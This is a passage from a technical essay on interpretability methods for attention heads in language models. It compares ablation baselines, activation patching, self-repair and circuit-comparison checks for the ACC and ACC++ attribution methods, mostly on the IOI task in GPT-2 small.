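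ACC and ACC++ hold facts fixed in the same way when they keep the outputs of all other components at their actual values. Suppose one component writes all 3 points along the first direction, and a backup component would have written the same 3 points if the main one had written nothing. If we turn off the main component and rerun the whole model, the backup writes the 3 points and the third token keeps 76% of the attention. If we subtract the main component's signal and recompute only this head's attention, the backup's output stays at its actual value of zero, and the third token's weight falls to 13%. The removal test correctly identifies the main component as the cause, but a full rerun would miss it.

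The test doesn't reveal the backup. An explanation of why the head attended can leave the backup out, since it wrote nothing, but someone who wants to stop the head from attending needs to know about it. Holding facts fixed also doesn't help with overdetermination, because the second cause is one of the facts held fixed. With two equal components, removing one leaves the weight at 0.41 because we keep the other at its actual 1.5 points.

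### Do counterfactual tests miss causes?

Mueller argues that this is a general weakness of interpretability research. Most methods intervene on one component at a time and count it as a cause if the output changes. Redundancy is common in neural networks, which can often lose many weights without performing much worse, so these methods probably miss many causes. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either is enough to bring a third neuron close to its maximum. On a text with both kinds of term, removing either neuron changes very little, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither contributes. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, also points out that a component may have had a role even if behaviour doesn't get worse after an intervention on it.

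This objection is much stronger against single removals than against ACC and ACC++. Attention scores are sums, so each of the two equal components contributes 1.5 points, whether or not removing it would change where the head attends. Mueller concedes that causes in neural networks are often additive, and that each can then be found from its own contribution. Softmax creates redundancy when one score is far above the others, but ACC++ handles this by removing signals cumulatively.

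Removing sets can miss a different kind of input, one that is needed together with others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) help to explain why in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They describe the inputs to a component as forming an OR gate if any one of them is enough, an AND gate if all of them are needed, and an ADDER gate if their effects add up. They prove that the smallest set of connections whose removal does the most damage contains every input to each OR gate and ADDER gate, but only one input to each AND gate, because an AND gate fails as soon as it loses any input.

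ACC++ searches for this kind of set, so the set tends to include redundant signals and can omit signals that the head needs jointly. The two equal components show both effects. With a threshold of 0.25, they behave like an OR gate, and ACC++ has to remove both. They behave like an AND gate when the threshold is 0.625, so ACC++ would stop after removing one and leave the other out of the set, even though the two are identical.

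Mueller considers two defenses of existing methods. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many candidates. Mueller disagrees because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and existing methods would then systematically miss those kinds. The second is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so partial causes still show up. Mueller answers that researchers usually apply a cutoff and report a list of the components that passed it. ACC++ does this too, but it also computes the attention weight after every removal. Publishing those weights next to the list would show, for example, that removing one of the two equal components lowered the weight from 0.76 to 0.41.

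In 2024 Mueller wrote that researchers had found preemption, in the form of backup heads, but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Chen and colleagues have since reported OR gates in language models, which typically connect backup paths for the same function. They identify these gates by comparing the effect of corrupting connections in a normal run with the effect of restoring connections in a corrupted run. If the cutoffs for the two procedures are not equally strict, some ADDER gates look like AND or OR gates, so part of the apparent redundancy could come from the cutoffs, as it does with the two equal components.

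### Is the signal enough on its own?

A necessary signal may not be sufficient, and a sufficient one may not be necessary. To test for sufficiency, we keep the selected signals and remove everything else from the destination vector:

$$\tilde{x}^d = \sum_{(c,k)\in M} u_k u_k^\top o_c^d$$

The source vectors stay as they were. If the head still attends to the chosen token, the signals were sufficient for it to do so, given those source tokens. The calculation is as cheap as the removal test, because it only requires adding up the selected rows of the contribution matrix instead of the remaining ones. For the two equal components, it gives these results:

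| Kept in the destination vector | Scores | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 0.76 |
| Only the two components' signals | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0.87 |
| Only one component's signal | 0, 0, 1.5, 0 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.25, either component is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. With a threshold of 0.625, neither is sufficient alone because both are necessary. The pair together is necessary and sufficient at either threshold.

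The pair alone attracts more attention than the intact vector does, because we have also removed the signals that favoured other tokens. With everything else gone, any signal that raises only the chosen token's score, however slightly, lifts its weight above the uniform share, so exceeding that share is a very weak test of sufficiency. Measuring how much of the original attention the signal preserves is more informative.

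A signal that suppresses a competing token can be necessary but far from sufficient. If a signal lowers the score of "John" from 6 to 1, removing it cuts the attention on "Mary" from 79% to 12%. If we keep only that signal, "Mary" scores 0, like every other token except "John", and gets 7.7% of the attention, barely more than the uniform share of 7.1%. Other signals are needed to direct the head to "Mary".

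A destination signal also needs something to match in the source tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a part of one model's query weights that responds strongly to forms of the verb "to be". On some of these verbs it responded strongly but had no causal importance, because it can affect attention only if a matching part of the key weights is active at an earlier token. A signal that is sufficient in one sentence may therefore do nothing in another, even if it is just as strong.

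Outside the ACC literature, some researchers test for both sufficiency and necessity by copying activations between two prompts. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) pair each logic problem with an altered version that has a different correct next step. To test sufficiency, they copy a head's activation from the original run into the altered one and measure how much of the original preference between the two answers returns. To test necessity, they copy in the opposite direction and measure how much of that preference disappears. For about 3% of heads, acting at the point where the model chooses its next step, the first copy restored most of the original behaviour and the second removed most of it. The rest of the model reacts to each change, so a head counts as highly necessary only if backup heads can't make up for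 its loss. This is a stricter requirement than the one in ACC and ACC++, which recompute only a single head's attention.

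## What changes if the signal is replaced instead of removed?

Removing everything a component wrote along a direction replaces that output with zero. This is a natural choice if the component normally writes nothing there. But some components write a substantial amount along a direction in every text and vary only around that amount. For these components, zero is a value that the head never receives, and it doesn't mean that the signal is absent.

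When Wang and colleagues switched off heads in GPT-2 small, they avoided setting the heads' outputs to zero because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant bias. When they did try zero, the results were noisy.

Suppose a head has only two source tokens, "Mary" and "John". One upstream component writes 6 along a query-side direction when Mary's name comes first, and 2 when John's does. Mary's scaled score exceeds John's by this amount minus 4, because the rest of the destination vector always favours "John" by 4. In a sentence where "Mary" comes first, different replacements give these results:

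| Component's output along the direction | Mary's score minus John's | Weight of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value, 6 | 2 | 88% |
| Average, 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Value from a sentence with the names swapped, 2 | −2 | 12% |
| Zero | −4 | 2% |

Setting the signal to zero gives "John" 98% of the attention, although it never gets more than 88% in a real sentence. Two thirds of the fall in the score difference comes from losing the constant 4, which does not depend on the order of the names. Because the signal varies around 4, the opposite of 6 is 2, not −6.

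All these replacements fit one formula. If $r_c$ is the reference output for component $c$, the new destination vector is

$$\tilde{x}^d = x^d - \sum_{(c,k)\in M} u_k u_k^\top \left(o_c^d - r_c\right)$$

Setting $r_c$ to zero gives the removal that ACC and ACC++ use. Other references answer different questions:

| Reference | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | Would the head still attend to this token if the components had written nothing along these directions? |
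| Average over a set of texts | Would it still attend there if they had written what they usually write in such texts? |
| Value from another prompt | Would it still attend there if they had written what they write in that prompt? |
| Opposite value | Would it attend to the other candidate instead? |

### Averages and other neutral values

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the deviation from that average. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. A large effect from zeroing is therefore evidence that the model depends on the head's output, but it may depend only on the constant average.

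The average depends on which texts go into it. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is part of what they wanted to remove. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that each token position had the same grammatical role throughout an average.

If ACC++ replaced every candidate signal with its average instead of zero, the head would no longer end up with uniform attention. Its attention would instead depend on the average destination vector. A previous-token head attends to the previous token in almost every text, so its weight there might never fall below the threshold. The test would then explain only how this prompt differs from the others in the set.

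Heads with nothing useful to move normally attend to the first token, so uniform attention isn't a natural resting state either. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) switched heads off in a way that resembles this default, by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. Those two positions already received 64% to 80% of the attention from the last token of their prompts. In Mistral-7B, doing this from the best-performing layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 45% to 66%, so it clearly didn't break the model. But this method changes the attention directly, so we can't use it to find out which signal caused the original attention.

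Another option is to learn the neutral value. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this optimal ablation. Training starts with the component's average output and adjusts it until the model predicts text as well as it can with that constant in place.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from another prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The first run uses the original prompt, and the second uses an altered prompt that lacks the information of interest. The third repeats one of these runs with a component's output copied from the other, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

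Wang and colleagues' path patching is closer to ACC, because it limits which parts of the model can react. To measure how one head affects the name movers' queries, they replace that head's output and freeze all the other heads at their original values. They save the resulting queries, then insert them into a final run to see how the answer changes. Feed-forward blocks between that head and the name movers still react, whereas ACC holds their outputs fixed.

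### Inverting the S-inhibition signal

Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from runs on altered sentences into the run on the original sentence, to separate the heads' position signal from their token signal, which identifies the repeated name. They then recomputed the rest of the model and measured the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before its final softmax.

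The sentences below illustrate the six combinations, with Anna and Paul as the random names. Each continues with "gave a drink to", and the first row is the original sentence.

| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul | Original | Random | 2.45 |
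| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary | Original | Inverted | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John | Inverted | Original | −0.99 |
| When Paul and Anna went to the store, Paul | Inverted | Random | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

A difference of 3.55 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". With both signals inverted, "John" is about 24 times as likely as "Mary", even though the input is still the original sentence. Inverting the position signal alone makes the wrong name more likely than the correct one, but inverting the token signal alone does not.

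The two effects roughly add up. Let $P$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let $T$ be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. The logit difference is then about

$$2.31P + 0.99T$$

with an average error of 7% of the baseline. The largest error is for the original position signal with an inverted token signal, where the formula gives 1.32 instead of 1.77.

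If we set both $P$ and $T$ to zero, the formula predicts no preference between the names. Removing the signals should have about this effect if zero is their neutral value, though Wang and colleagues never tested a neutral position signal. A lost preference would be weak evidence about what the signals contain, because unrelated damage to the heads could also cause it. Such damage is much less likely to make the model choose "John" almost as confidently as it had chosen "Mary". Wang and colleagues also found that inverting both signals moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

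Inverting a signal can also reveal an effect that the threshold in ACC++ would hide. Suppose one signal in the earlier example with 14 source tokens adds 1.5 to Mary's score and subtracts 1.5 from John's.

| Signal | Mary's score | John's score | Weight of "Mary" | Weight of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 79% | 4% |
| Removed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 33% | 33% |
| Inverted | 1 | 4 | 4% | 79% |

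Removing the signal leaves the attention on "Mary" well above the 17.9% threshold, so ACC++ would still count the head as attending to that name. But this signal alone determines which of the two names gets more attention.

The one-dimensional inhibition signal in *Talking Heads* is much like this one. It lies on one side of zero when the mover head should avoid the first name and on the other side when it should avoid the second, so zero is a reasonable neutral value here. Deleting the most important component of one inhibition head usually reduced the mover's preference for the right name by only 7–14%, measured as the difference in attention between the two names. Setting a head's output to different points along the same line could switch the mover's attention to the other name. Random heads and other components had no such effect. However, the researcher chooses the point, so a switch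 at an extreme value would show only that the mover can respond to the signal.

Wang and colleagues traced the position signal to the induction and duplicate-token heads. Copying those heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as copying the S-inhibition outputs did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name, because copying S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer beginnings but the same distance left the logit difference almost unchanged.

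The experiment doesn't show which directions carry either signal, because it replaced the heads' entire outputs. "Position signal" here means whatever in those outputs changes when the first two names trade places.

### Exchanging a subspace between two stories

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) swapped individual subspaces between prompts in a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

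Prakash and colleagues hypothesized that the model marks each drink as the first or the second, and that the last token of the prompt receives a copy of the correct drink's mark, called the pointer. Attention heads would then find the drink whose own mark, called the address, matches the pointer, and copy that drink's name to the last token. The researchers call this a lookback.

To test this, they wrote second stories that introduce the characters and containers in the opposite order and use new drinks. Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They copied the vector at the last token of the second story into the same place in the first. There are three likely outcomes:

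- **Coffee:** the copied vector made no difference.
- **Tea:** it already contained the answer to the second story.
- **Beer:** it contained a pointer to the first drink, which led the model to the first drink of the original story.

Across 80 pairs of stories, copying the vector at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", which is not the answer to either story. Copying it after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to use the pointer to fetch the drink between layers 52 and 56. Removing the pointer could have shown that the model needed it to answer "coffee", but not that it meant "the first drink".

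The exchange worked with the full vector and also with a selected subspace. If $W$ is the projection onto that subspace, $h_o$ the vector from the original story and $h_c$ the one from the other story, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W)\,h_o + W h_c$$

The first term alone would remove the signal without replacing it. The directions come from a singular value decomposition of 500 residual vectors, whereas ACC decomposes the QK matrix. Prakash and colleagues trained a mask to choose directions that produced the predicted answer, with a penalty for using more of them, and validated it on another 80 examples. Directions chosen by their effect may work through a route the model doesn't normally use, a problem known as the subspace patching illusion.

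Another of their experiments shows why it matters which side of the attention we change. The model builds both the pointer and the address from marks at the characters' and containers' tokens. When Prakash and colleagues exchanged those marks, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the new pointer still matched the new address. When they also froze the vectors at the drink tokens, which contain the address, only the pointer changed and the model gave the other drink. This worked between layers 20 and 34. Removing the marks from both sides, unlike exchanging them, would have destroyed the match.

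The main results measure the model's answers, so the change in attention is inferred from them. Whole-vector exchanges gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but Prakash and colleagues lacked the computing resources to exchange subspaces in those models. On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, the pointer appeared at layers 33 to 51 of the 70B model, almost the same range as before, but in a significantly different subspace. A subspace found on one kind of story may therefore not be the right one to exchange in another.

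### How much the baseline matters

Replacing a signal with zero or with its average should give similar results when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern when it compared how much each replacement reduced accuracy on grammar tests. In five model families with average activations near zero, the correlation between the two sets of reductions was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, it was 0.541. Much of the work on ACC uses GPT-2 small, so the baseline is worth checking there.

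Zero and the average also gave similar results in other comparisons on newer models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) switched off groups of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in five models on six tasks. The correlation between the accuracy losses with zero and with the average was 0.97 for these groups, and 0.80 to 0.86 for groups of individual neurons in the main comparison. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off five heads of Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on a set of maths problems by 40.6% with zero and 36.3% with the average.

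Results from different replacement values agree less when researchers replace most of a model at once. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits by replacing everything outside them with values from another prompt. When it used averages instead, two circuits for completing code documentation had zero accuracy, while a circuit for the same task in a third model still reached 92%. Averages can also do more damage than zeros. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage in its image networks.

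Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing a block's output with replacing it with the output from another prompt in *Beyond Importance*, using 500 pairs of similar prompts for each task. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the output of the first feed-forward block at the last token of "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. Across all their factual prompts, replacing this block's output had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it, measured by the squared change in the model's preference for the right answer. The block ranked first of 24 in importance by their measure, which is the effect of replacement minus the effect of zeroing, but ninth by the effect of zeroing alone.

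A simple linear model helps explain the difference. Suppose a component's contribution has mean $\mu$ and variance $V$, and affects the answer linearly. The expected squared change in the answer is $\mu^2 + V$ if we set the contribution to zero and $2V$ if we replace it with an independent sample from the same distribution. Replacement has the larger effect when $V$ is greater than $\mu^2$. For the component that writes 6 or 2 equally often, $\mu$ is 4 and $V$ is 4, so the expected squared change is 20 for zeroing and 8 for replacement. In this model, the ratio of the replacement effect to the zeroing effect is at most 2, so the measured 2.31 must also reflect something the model leaves out, such as nonlinear effects.

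The result also depends on the task. On IOI sentences, Guo and colleagues found that replacement did more harm than zeroing in attention layers 9 and 10, which contain the name movers, while zeroing did more harm in the first feed-forward block. The ranking of methods that estimate importance can also change. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that were strong at predicting the effects of replacement did much worse at predicting the effects of zeroing. None of these comparisons measured a single signal's effect on an attention weight, so we can't tell from them how often ACC++ would select different signals with another baseline.

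### What replacement costs

Franco and colleagues stress that ACC++ needs only one forward pass and no counterfactual prompts. Replacing a signal with its value from another prompt requires a second pass, on that prompt. If we want to know only how one head's attention changes, we can then use the same arithmetic as for removal.

Measuring the effect on the model's answer takes much more computation. Path patching needs two passes to collect the outputs for a pair of prompts, and two more for each head it tests. Testing all 108 heads in the layers before name mover 9.9 would take 218 passes per pair. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs, so the total would be over 43,000 passes.

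Finding suitable prompts can be harder than running them. The tokens have to line up, so Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are single tokens. Prakash and colleagues had to create a new set of stories because small changes to the existing ones could make them incoherent. In one BigToM story, opening a gate releases water and causes a flood, so the story no longer makes sense if the gate stays closed. Most ordinary text has no obvious matching prompt, but ACC++ can still remove signals from it.

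The choice of baseline is also arbitrary with a matched prompt, because the result depends on which prompt the researcher picks. Any of these replacements can produce a combination of values that no real text would produce.

Replacing a signal with its average is an easier compromise, since it requires a sample of text but no matched pairs. Franco and colleagues already store activations from The Pile to find descriptions for their signals. The same data could be used to calculate how much each component writes along each direction on average. If that average is close to zero, removing the signal and replacing it with the average would give nearly the same result. Otherwise, the difference between the two results would show how much of the removal's effect comes from the constant part of the signal.

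## How is the counterfactual checked in the running model?

ACC and ACC++ recompute only one head's attention, so they don't show whether the model would give a different answer without the signal. The answer might stay the same because the head copies much the same information from another token, a second head supplies what the first no longer does, or later layers compensate. To find out, researchers subtract the signal during a forward pass and let the rest of the model run.

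### Global and local interventions

Franco and Crovella designed a test of this kind in 2024, a year before ACC. They gave GPT-2 small 256 IOI prompts, built from 15 templates and 106 names, and traced signals backwards from the three name movers. Wherever a head put more than half its attention on one token, they kept the smallest set of upstream heads that supplied at least 70% of the total contribution along the signal directions. Each link from an upstream head to a receiving head is an edge in the resulting graph and runs through either the destination token or the source token. They left out edges that appeared in fewer than 65 of the 256 prompts.

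To test an edge, they take the upstream head's output $o$ at the relevant token and project it onto the receiving head's signal directions:

$$\Delta = P\,o$$

Ablation subtracts $\Delta$, and boosting adds it a second time. A global intervention makes this change in the upstream head's output, so it can affect every later component. A local intervention makes it only in the receiving head's input, so it can affect other components only through that head's output.

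For a destination signal, the local version makes the same removal that ACC calculates. The receiving head's attention changes as calculated, and the later layers then process the head's new output. Franco and Crovella subtract the signal after the normalization step, scaled by the original normalization factor, which keeps that factor unchanged.

The 2024 test matches ACC++ less closely for source signals, because ACC++ removes a source signal from every available source token, while the test changes only the attended token. In the earlier four-token example, the attention weight fell to 13% when the signal was removed from only the attended token, but only to 53% when it was removed from every source token, so the test may overstate the effect of source signals. Changing a head's input at a source token can also change what the head copies from there, so part of the effect on the answer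 could come from the copied content rather than from attention.

Franco and Crovella measure the effect on the answer as

$$F\big(X \mid \mathrm{do}(x \leftarrow x \pm \Delta)\big) - F(X)$$

where $F(X)$ is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one on prompt $X$. A negative value means that the model got worse at the task. Ablating almost any of the edges they tested made the model worse, and boosting the same edges made it better. Edges with a larger contribution to the receiving head's score generally had a larger effect on the answer too.

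Boosting makes it much harder to dismiss these results as general damage. If any change to the vectors simply degraded GPT-2's performance, adding $\Delta$ should degrade it about as much as subtracting $\Delta$. Boosting and removal don't have to have equally large effects, though. Suppose again that "Mary" has a scaled score of 4, "John" has 1 and the other 12 tokens have 0. Removing a signal worth one point to "Mary" lowers her attention weight from 79% to 58%, a loss of 21 percentage points. Adding a second copy of the signal instead raises the weight from 79% to 91%, a gain of only 12 points, because the weight was already high.

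Removing the signal globally sometimes had more effect than removing it locally, presumably because several heads read the same signal. In other cases local removal had more effect, and Franco and Crovella suspect that this is because other components modified the signal on its way through the model. For edges that enter name mover 10.0 through the token "Mary", the effect of local removal on the answer was proportional to the fall in the head's attention score. The effect of global removal was generally not proportional to that fall, which is expected if the signal also reached the answer by other routes.

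### Is the random control the right size?

We can't learn much about a signal from a drop in performance if subtracting any similar vector would cause the same drop. For comparison, Franco and Crovella repeated the interventions with as many directions as the signal had, picked at random from the singular directions that the receiving head was not using for this pair of tokens.

Franco and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison for ACC++ in 2026. They removed and boosted subsets of the selected signals on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. These interventions often had a measurable effect on the models' performance, and intervening on random signals had much weaker effects. They report intervention effects only for IOI, so we don't know whether removing the signals changes the answers on the pronoun and later-year tasks.

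The 2024 control matches the number of directions but not the length of the vector. An edge enters the graph only if the upstream head writes a lot along the signal directions, and the same head will usually write less along other directions. Suppose it writes 3 and 2 along two signal directions, and 0.5 along each of two random ones. The signal then has a length of 3.6 and the control a length of 0.7, so a fivefold difference in their effects could come from length alone. Rescaling the control to a length of 3.6 would rule this out.

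The control could also be longer than the signal. Franco and Crovella describe the control as a projection of the residual vector, and the signal as a projection of a single head's output. Taken literally, this means the control contains what every upstream component wrote along the random directions. If the control is longer, a weak effect from removing it is more impressive. Reporting both lengths would show which is longer.

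This control has a second problem, at least for the attention score. The rule for separating signal from noise classes directions as unused because their terms add up to zero or less. Removing a few of these terms at random will therefore, on average, leave the score unchanged or raise it slightly, so a weak effect on attention is partly a result of how the directions are chosen. This does not apply to the effect on the answer, because a global intervention also affects heads that may use those directions.

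### How little the vector changes

Franco and Crovella stress that their interventions are small. The cosine similarity between the residual vector before and after a local intervention was generally above 0.999, and the vector's length typically changed by less than 1%. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.999 differ by about 4.5% of that length, so a typical intervention moved the vector by less than about 4.5%.

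For ACC++, the cosine similarity after ablation was close to 0.99, which corresponds to a difference of about 14% of the vector's length. That is three times the earlier difference, even though the two cosine similarities are almost the same. Franco and colleagues still conclude that large, unnatural changes to the residual vector don't explain the effects on behaviour.

I think that is right about gross damage, but a high cosine similarity doesn't show that the model could ordinarily produce the altered vector.

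Suppose a residual vector has a length of 100, and its component along a signal direction is always between 2 and 4 in real text. Changing that component from 3 to zero gives the head a value it never receives in real text, yet the cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors is 0.9995, and the length changes by only 0.05%. Both measures compare the change with the whole vector, most of which the head does not use. It would be better to compare the change with the usual variation along the signal directions.

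### Parallel and serial paths

Franco and Crovella also removed several edges at once to test whether the structure of the graph was right. If two edges lie on parallel paths, their effects should add up, because each carries its own contribution. If they lie on the same path, removing one leaves less for the other to carry. Suppose one path adds 2 to the logit difference and a parallel path adds 1. Removing an edge from each path lowers the logit difference by 3, but removing two edges from the first path lowers it by only 2.

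The results often followed this pattern. In one of the larger tests, they removed all the outgoing edges of two first-layer heads, 0.9 and 0.11. Global removal had a significant effect for each head and a larger effect for both together. Local removal at the receiving heads had a smaller effect, which they take as a sign of redundant paths in the model. The traced graph shows such paths as a lattice connecting the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 with the three name movers. For edges in series, the effects were frequently not additive.

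The results for serial edges are more informative than those for parallel paths. Small changes to any smooth function have roughly additive effects, wherever they are made, so additive effects on parallel paths would not be surprising even if the graph were partly wrong. Smoothness does not as easily explain why the effects of serial edges failed to add up.

### The exception at name mover 9.6

Name mover 9.6 behaved differently from the others. When Franco and Crovella locally removed the signals that reach it through the final "to", its attention score for the right name fell as expected, but the model got better at the task. The more the score fell, the more the logit difference rose. Boosting the signals locally made the model worse at the task. Removing the same signals globally hurt performance, as usual.

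Franco and Crovella suggest that head 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers. Another possible explanation is that they measured the attention score, which can fall while the attention weight rises. Suppose "Mary" has a scaled score of 4, "John" has 3.5 and 12 other tokens have 0. A signal that makes the head attend to names in general contributes 0.5 to Mary's score and 2.5 to John's. Removing this signal lowers Mary's score to 3.5 but raises its attention weight from about 0.55 to 0.69, because John's score falls further.

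| Signal | Mary's score | John's score | Weight of "Mary" | Weight of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 3.5 | 55% | 33% |
| Removed | 3.5 | 1 | 69% | 6% |

Removing this signal lowers Mary's score, but the head then copies more of "Mary" and much less of "John". The 2024 method would select such a signal because it uses only the score of the attended token. Plotting the attention weights of both names during the intervention would show whether this happened in head 9.6. ACC++ checks the weight of the attended token, so it could not report this signal alone as the reason for the attention.

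### Self-repair

The opposite exception, where removing something important barely changes the answer, is much more common. When later components compensate for the removal, researchers call it self-repair. The first known example was in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers and the margin for the right name hardly fell.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a larger model recalling facts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, another attention layer compensated. Only a few later layers reacted to any one replacement. The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training.

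Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then removed individual heads and measured the effects across the full range of the models' training text. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was noisy and usually incomplete. They traced it partly to the final normalization step. If removing a head's output shortens the residual vector, normalization scales up everything that remains, including whatever else supports the same answer. This rescaling should matter little for a single signal whose removal changes the vector's length by less than 1%.

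In the IOI task, much of the compensation comes from heads that normally work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures how much of the self-repair each later component explains. If $x_c$ is component $c$'s direct contribution to the logit difference before the name movers are gone and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards, its share is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

with the sum taken over all components after the name movers. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together explain 39%. These are "negative" heads, which lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict.

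Suppose the direct effect of removing the name movers is a 3-point drop in logit difference. A backup head's contribution then rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and a negative head's rises from −1.5 to −0.5. Each increase offsets 1 point of the drop, so the logit difference falls by 1 instead of 3. The backup head replaced some of the lost contribution, while the negative head only opposed the weakened prediction less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent self-repair on IOI is of the second kind, a reduction in opposition that already exists in the intact model.

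The name movers' output also makes some later heads attend more to the names and others attend less. Removing one signal can therefore change the attention of several later heads. ACC and ACC++ avoid this complication when they select signals, but it arises when those signals are tested in the running model.

### What an unchanged answer means

Suppose we remove a signal from the input of name mover 9.9, and its attention to "Mary" falls from 79% to 12%. Its direct contribution to the logit difference falls from 2 to 0.3, but later heads make up the missing 1.7 points and the model's answer stays the same. The signal was necessary for 9.9 to attend to "Mary", but not for the model to answer correctly.

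A changed answer supports the claim about attention, but an unchanged answer doesn't count against it. We can test the claim directly by recording the receiving head's attention weight during the same run. If a local removal doesn't lower the weight, either the decomposition or the code is wrong. To check whether compensation explains the unchanged answer, we can hold the later components at their original outputs. If the answer still doesn't change, the head's attention to this token had little direct influence on it.

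Another way is to disable the backups and repeat the experiment. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this idea to find backup components. Let $E(c)$ be the effect of removing component $c$ from the intact model, and $E(c \mid S)$ its effect when a chosen set $S$ is already gone. The method ranks components by the increase,

$$E(c \mid S) - E(c)$$

A backup head has little effect while the name movers are working and a large effect when they are removed. In the experiments, comparing these effects recovered backups specific to the chosen set and identified components that carry out the repair. The same comparison would also work for signals. If a signal has no effect on the answer in the intact model but a clear effect when the backups are removed, redundancy was hiding its role.

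### Agreement with published circuits

Researchers also compare traced circuits with ones that others found by different methods. In 2024, Franco and Crovella compared their trace with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They kept only the edges that appeared more than 170 times in the 256 prompts, which left 21 heads. Because the trace started from the name movers, only 16 of the 26 published heads could appear in it, and 11 did. Precision, the share of traced heads that belong to the published circuit, was therefore 11/21, or 0.52. Recall, the share of those 16 heads that the trace found, was 11/16, or 0.69.

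Those 16 heads include the three name movers where the trace began, so the trace was almost certain to find them. Without those three, 8 of the other 18 heads in the trace are among the 13 remaining published heads. Choosing 18 heads at random from the other 118 in the first ten layers would give about two matches. The agreement is clearly better than chance, but less impressive than a recall of 0.69 suggests. Comparison with a trace that used whole residual vectors instead of signals is more useful. That trace missed most of the published heads, which is good evidence that the singular directions help to find the right components.

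ACC and ACC++ went through similar comparisons on more tasks and models. For ACC, Franco and Crovella used the first circuit reported for each task and model as the reference, and found that their circuits performed about as well as those from other methods. ACC++ did about as well as ACC with far fewer edges. Franco and colleagues also tried recomputing the attributions after every removal, which should help when signals depend on each other, but rejected this because it produced lower-quality circuits. If they judged quality by overlap with the published circuits, then those circuits influenced the choice of method, and the final agreement is less independent than it looks.

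The signals could also be wrong even if two lists of heads match. Two methods could agree that head 8.6 influences head 9.9 but identify completely different directions as carrying that influence. The published circuit also summarizes many prompts, while ACC++ traces one prompt at a time. Its traces show that GPT-2 small uses different circuits depending on which name comes first, so no single reference circuit could match all of them.

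Low precision is just as hard to interpret, because the published circuit may be incomplete. Head 2.8 attends to the verb ("gave" in the standard example) and sends signals to the previous-token head 4.11 and the S-inhibition head 8.6. Wang and colleagues' published circuit doesn't include head 2.8, so the comparison would count it as a mistake. But when Franco and Crovella removed the signals it sends, the model's performance on the task changed.

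## When does removing a subspace give a misleading answer?

Changing a signal can change the model's answer even when the model doesn't normally use that signal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for activation patching, which replaces a signal with its value from another prompt. The patch can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

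### How a patch can open an unused route

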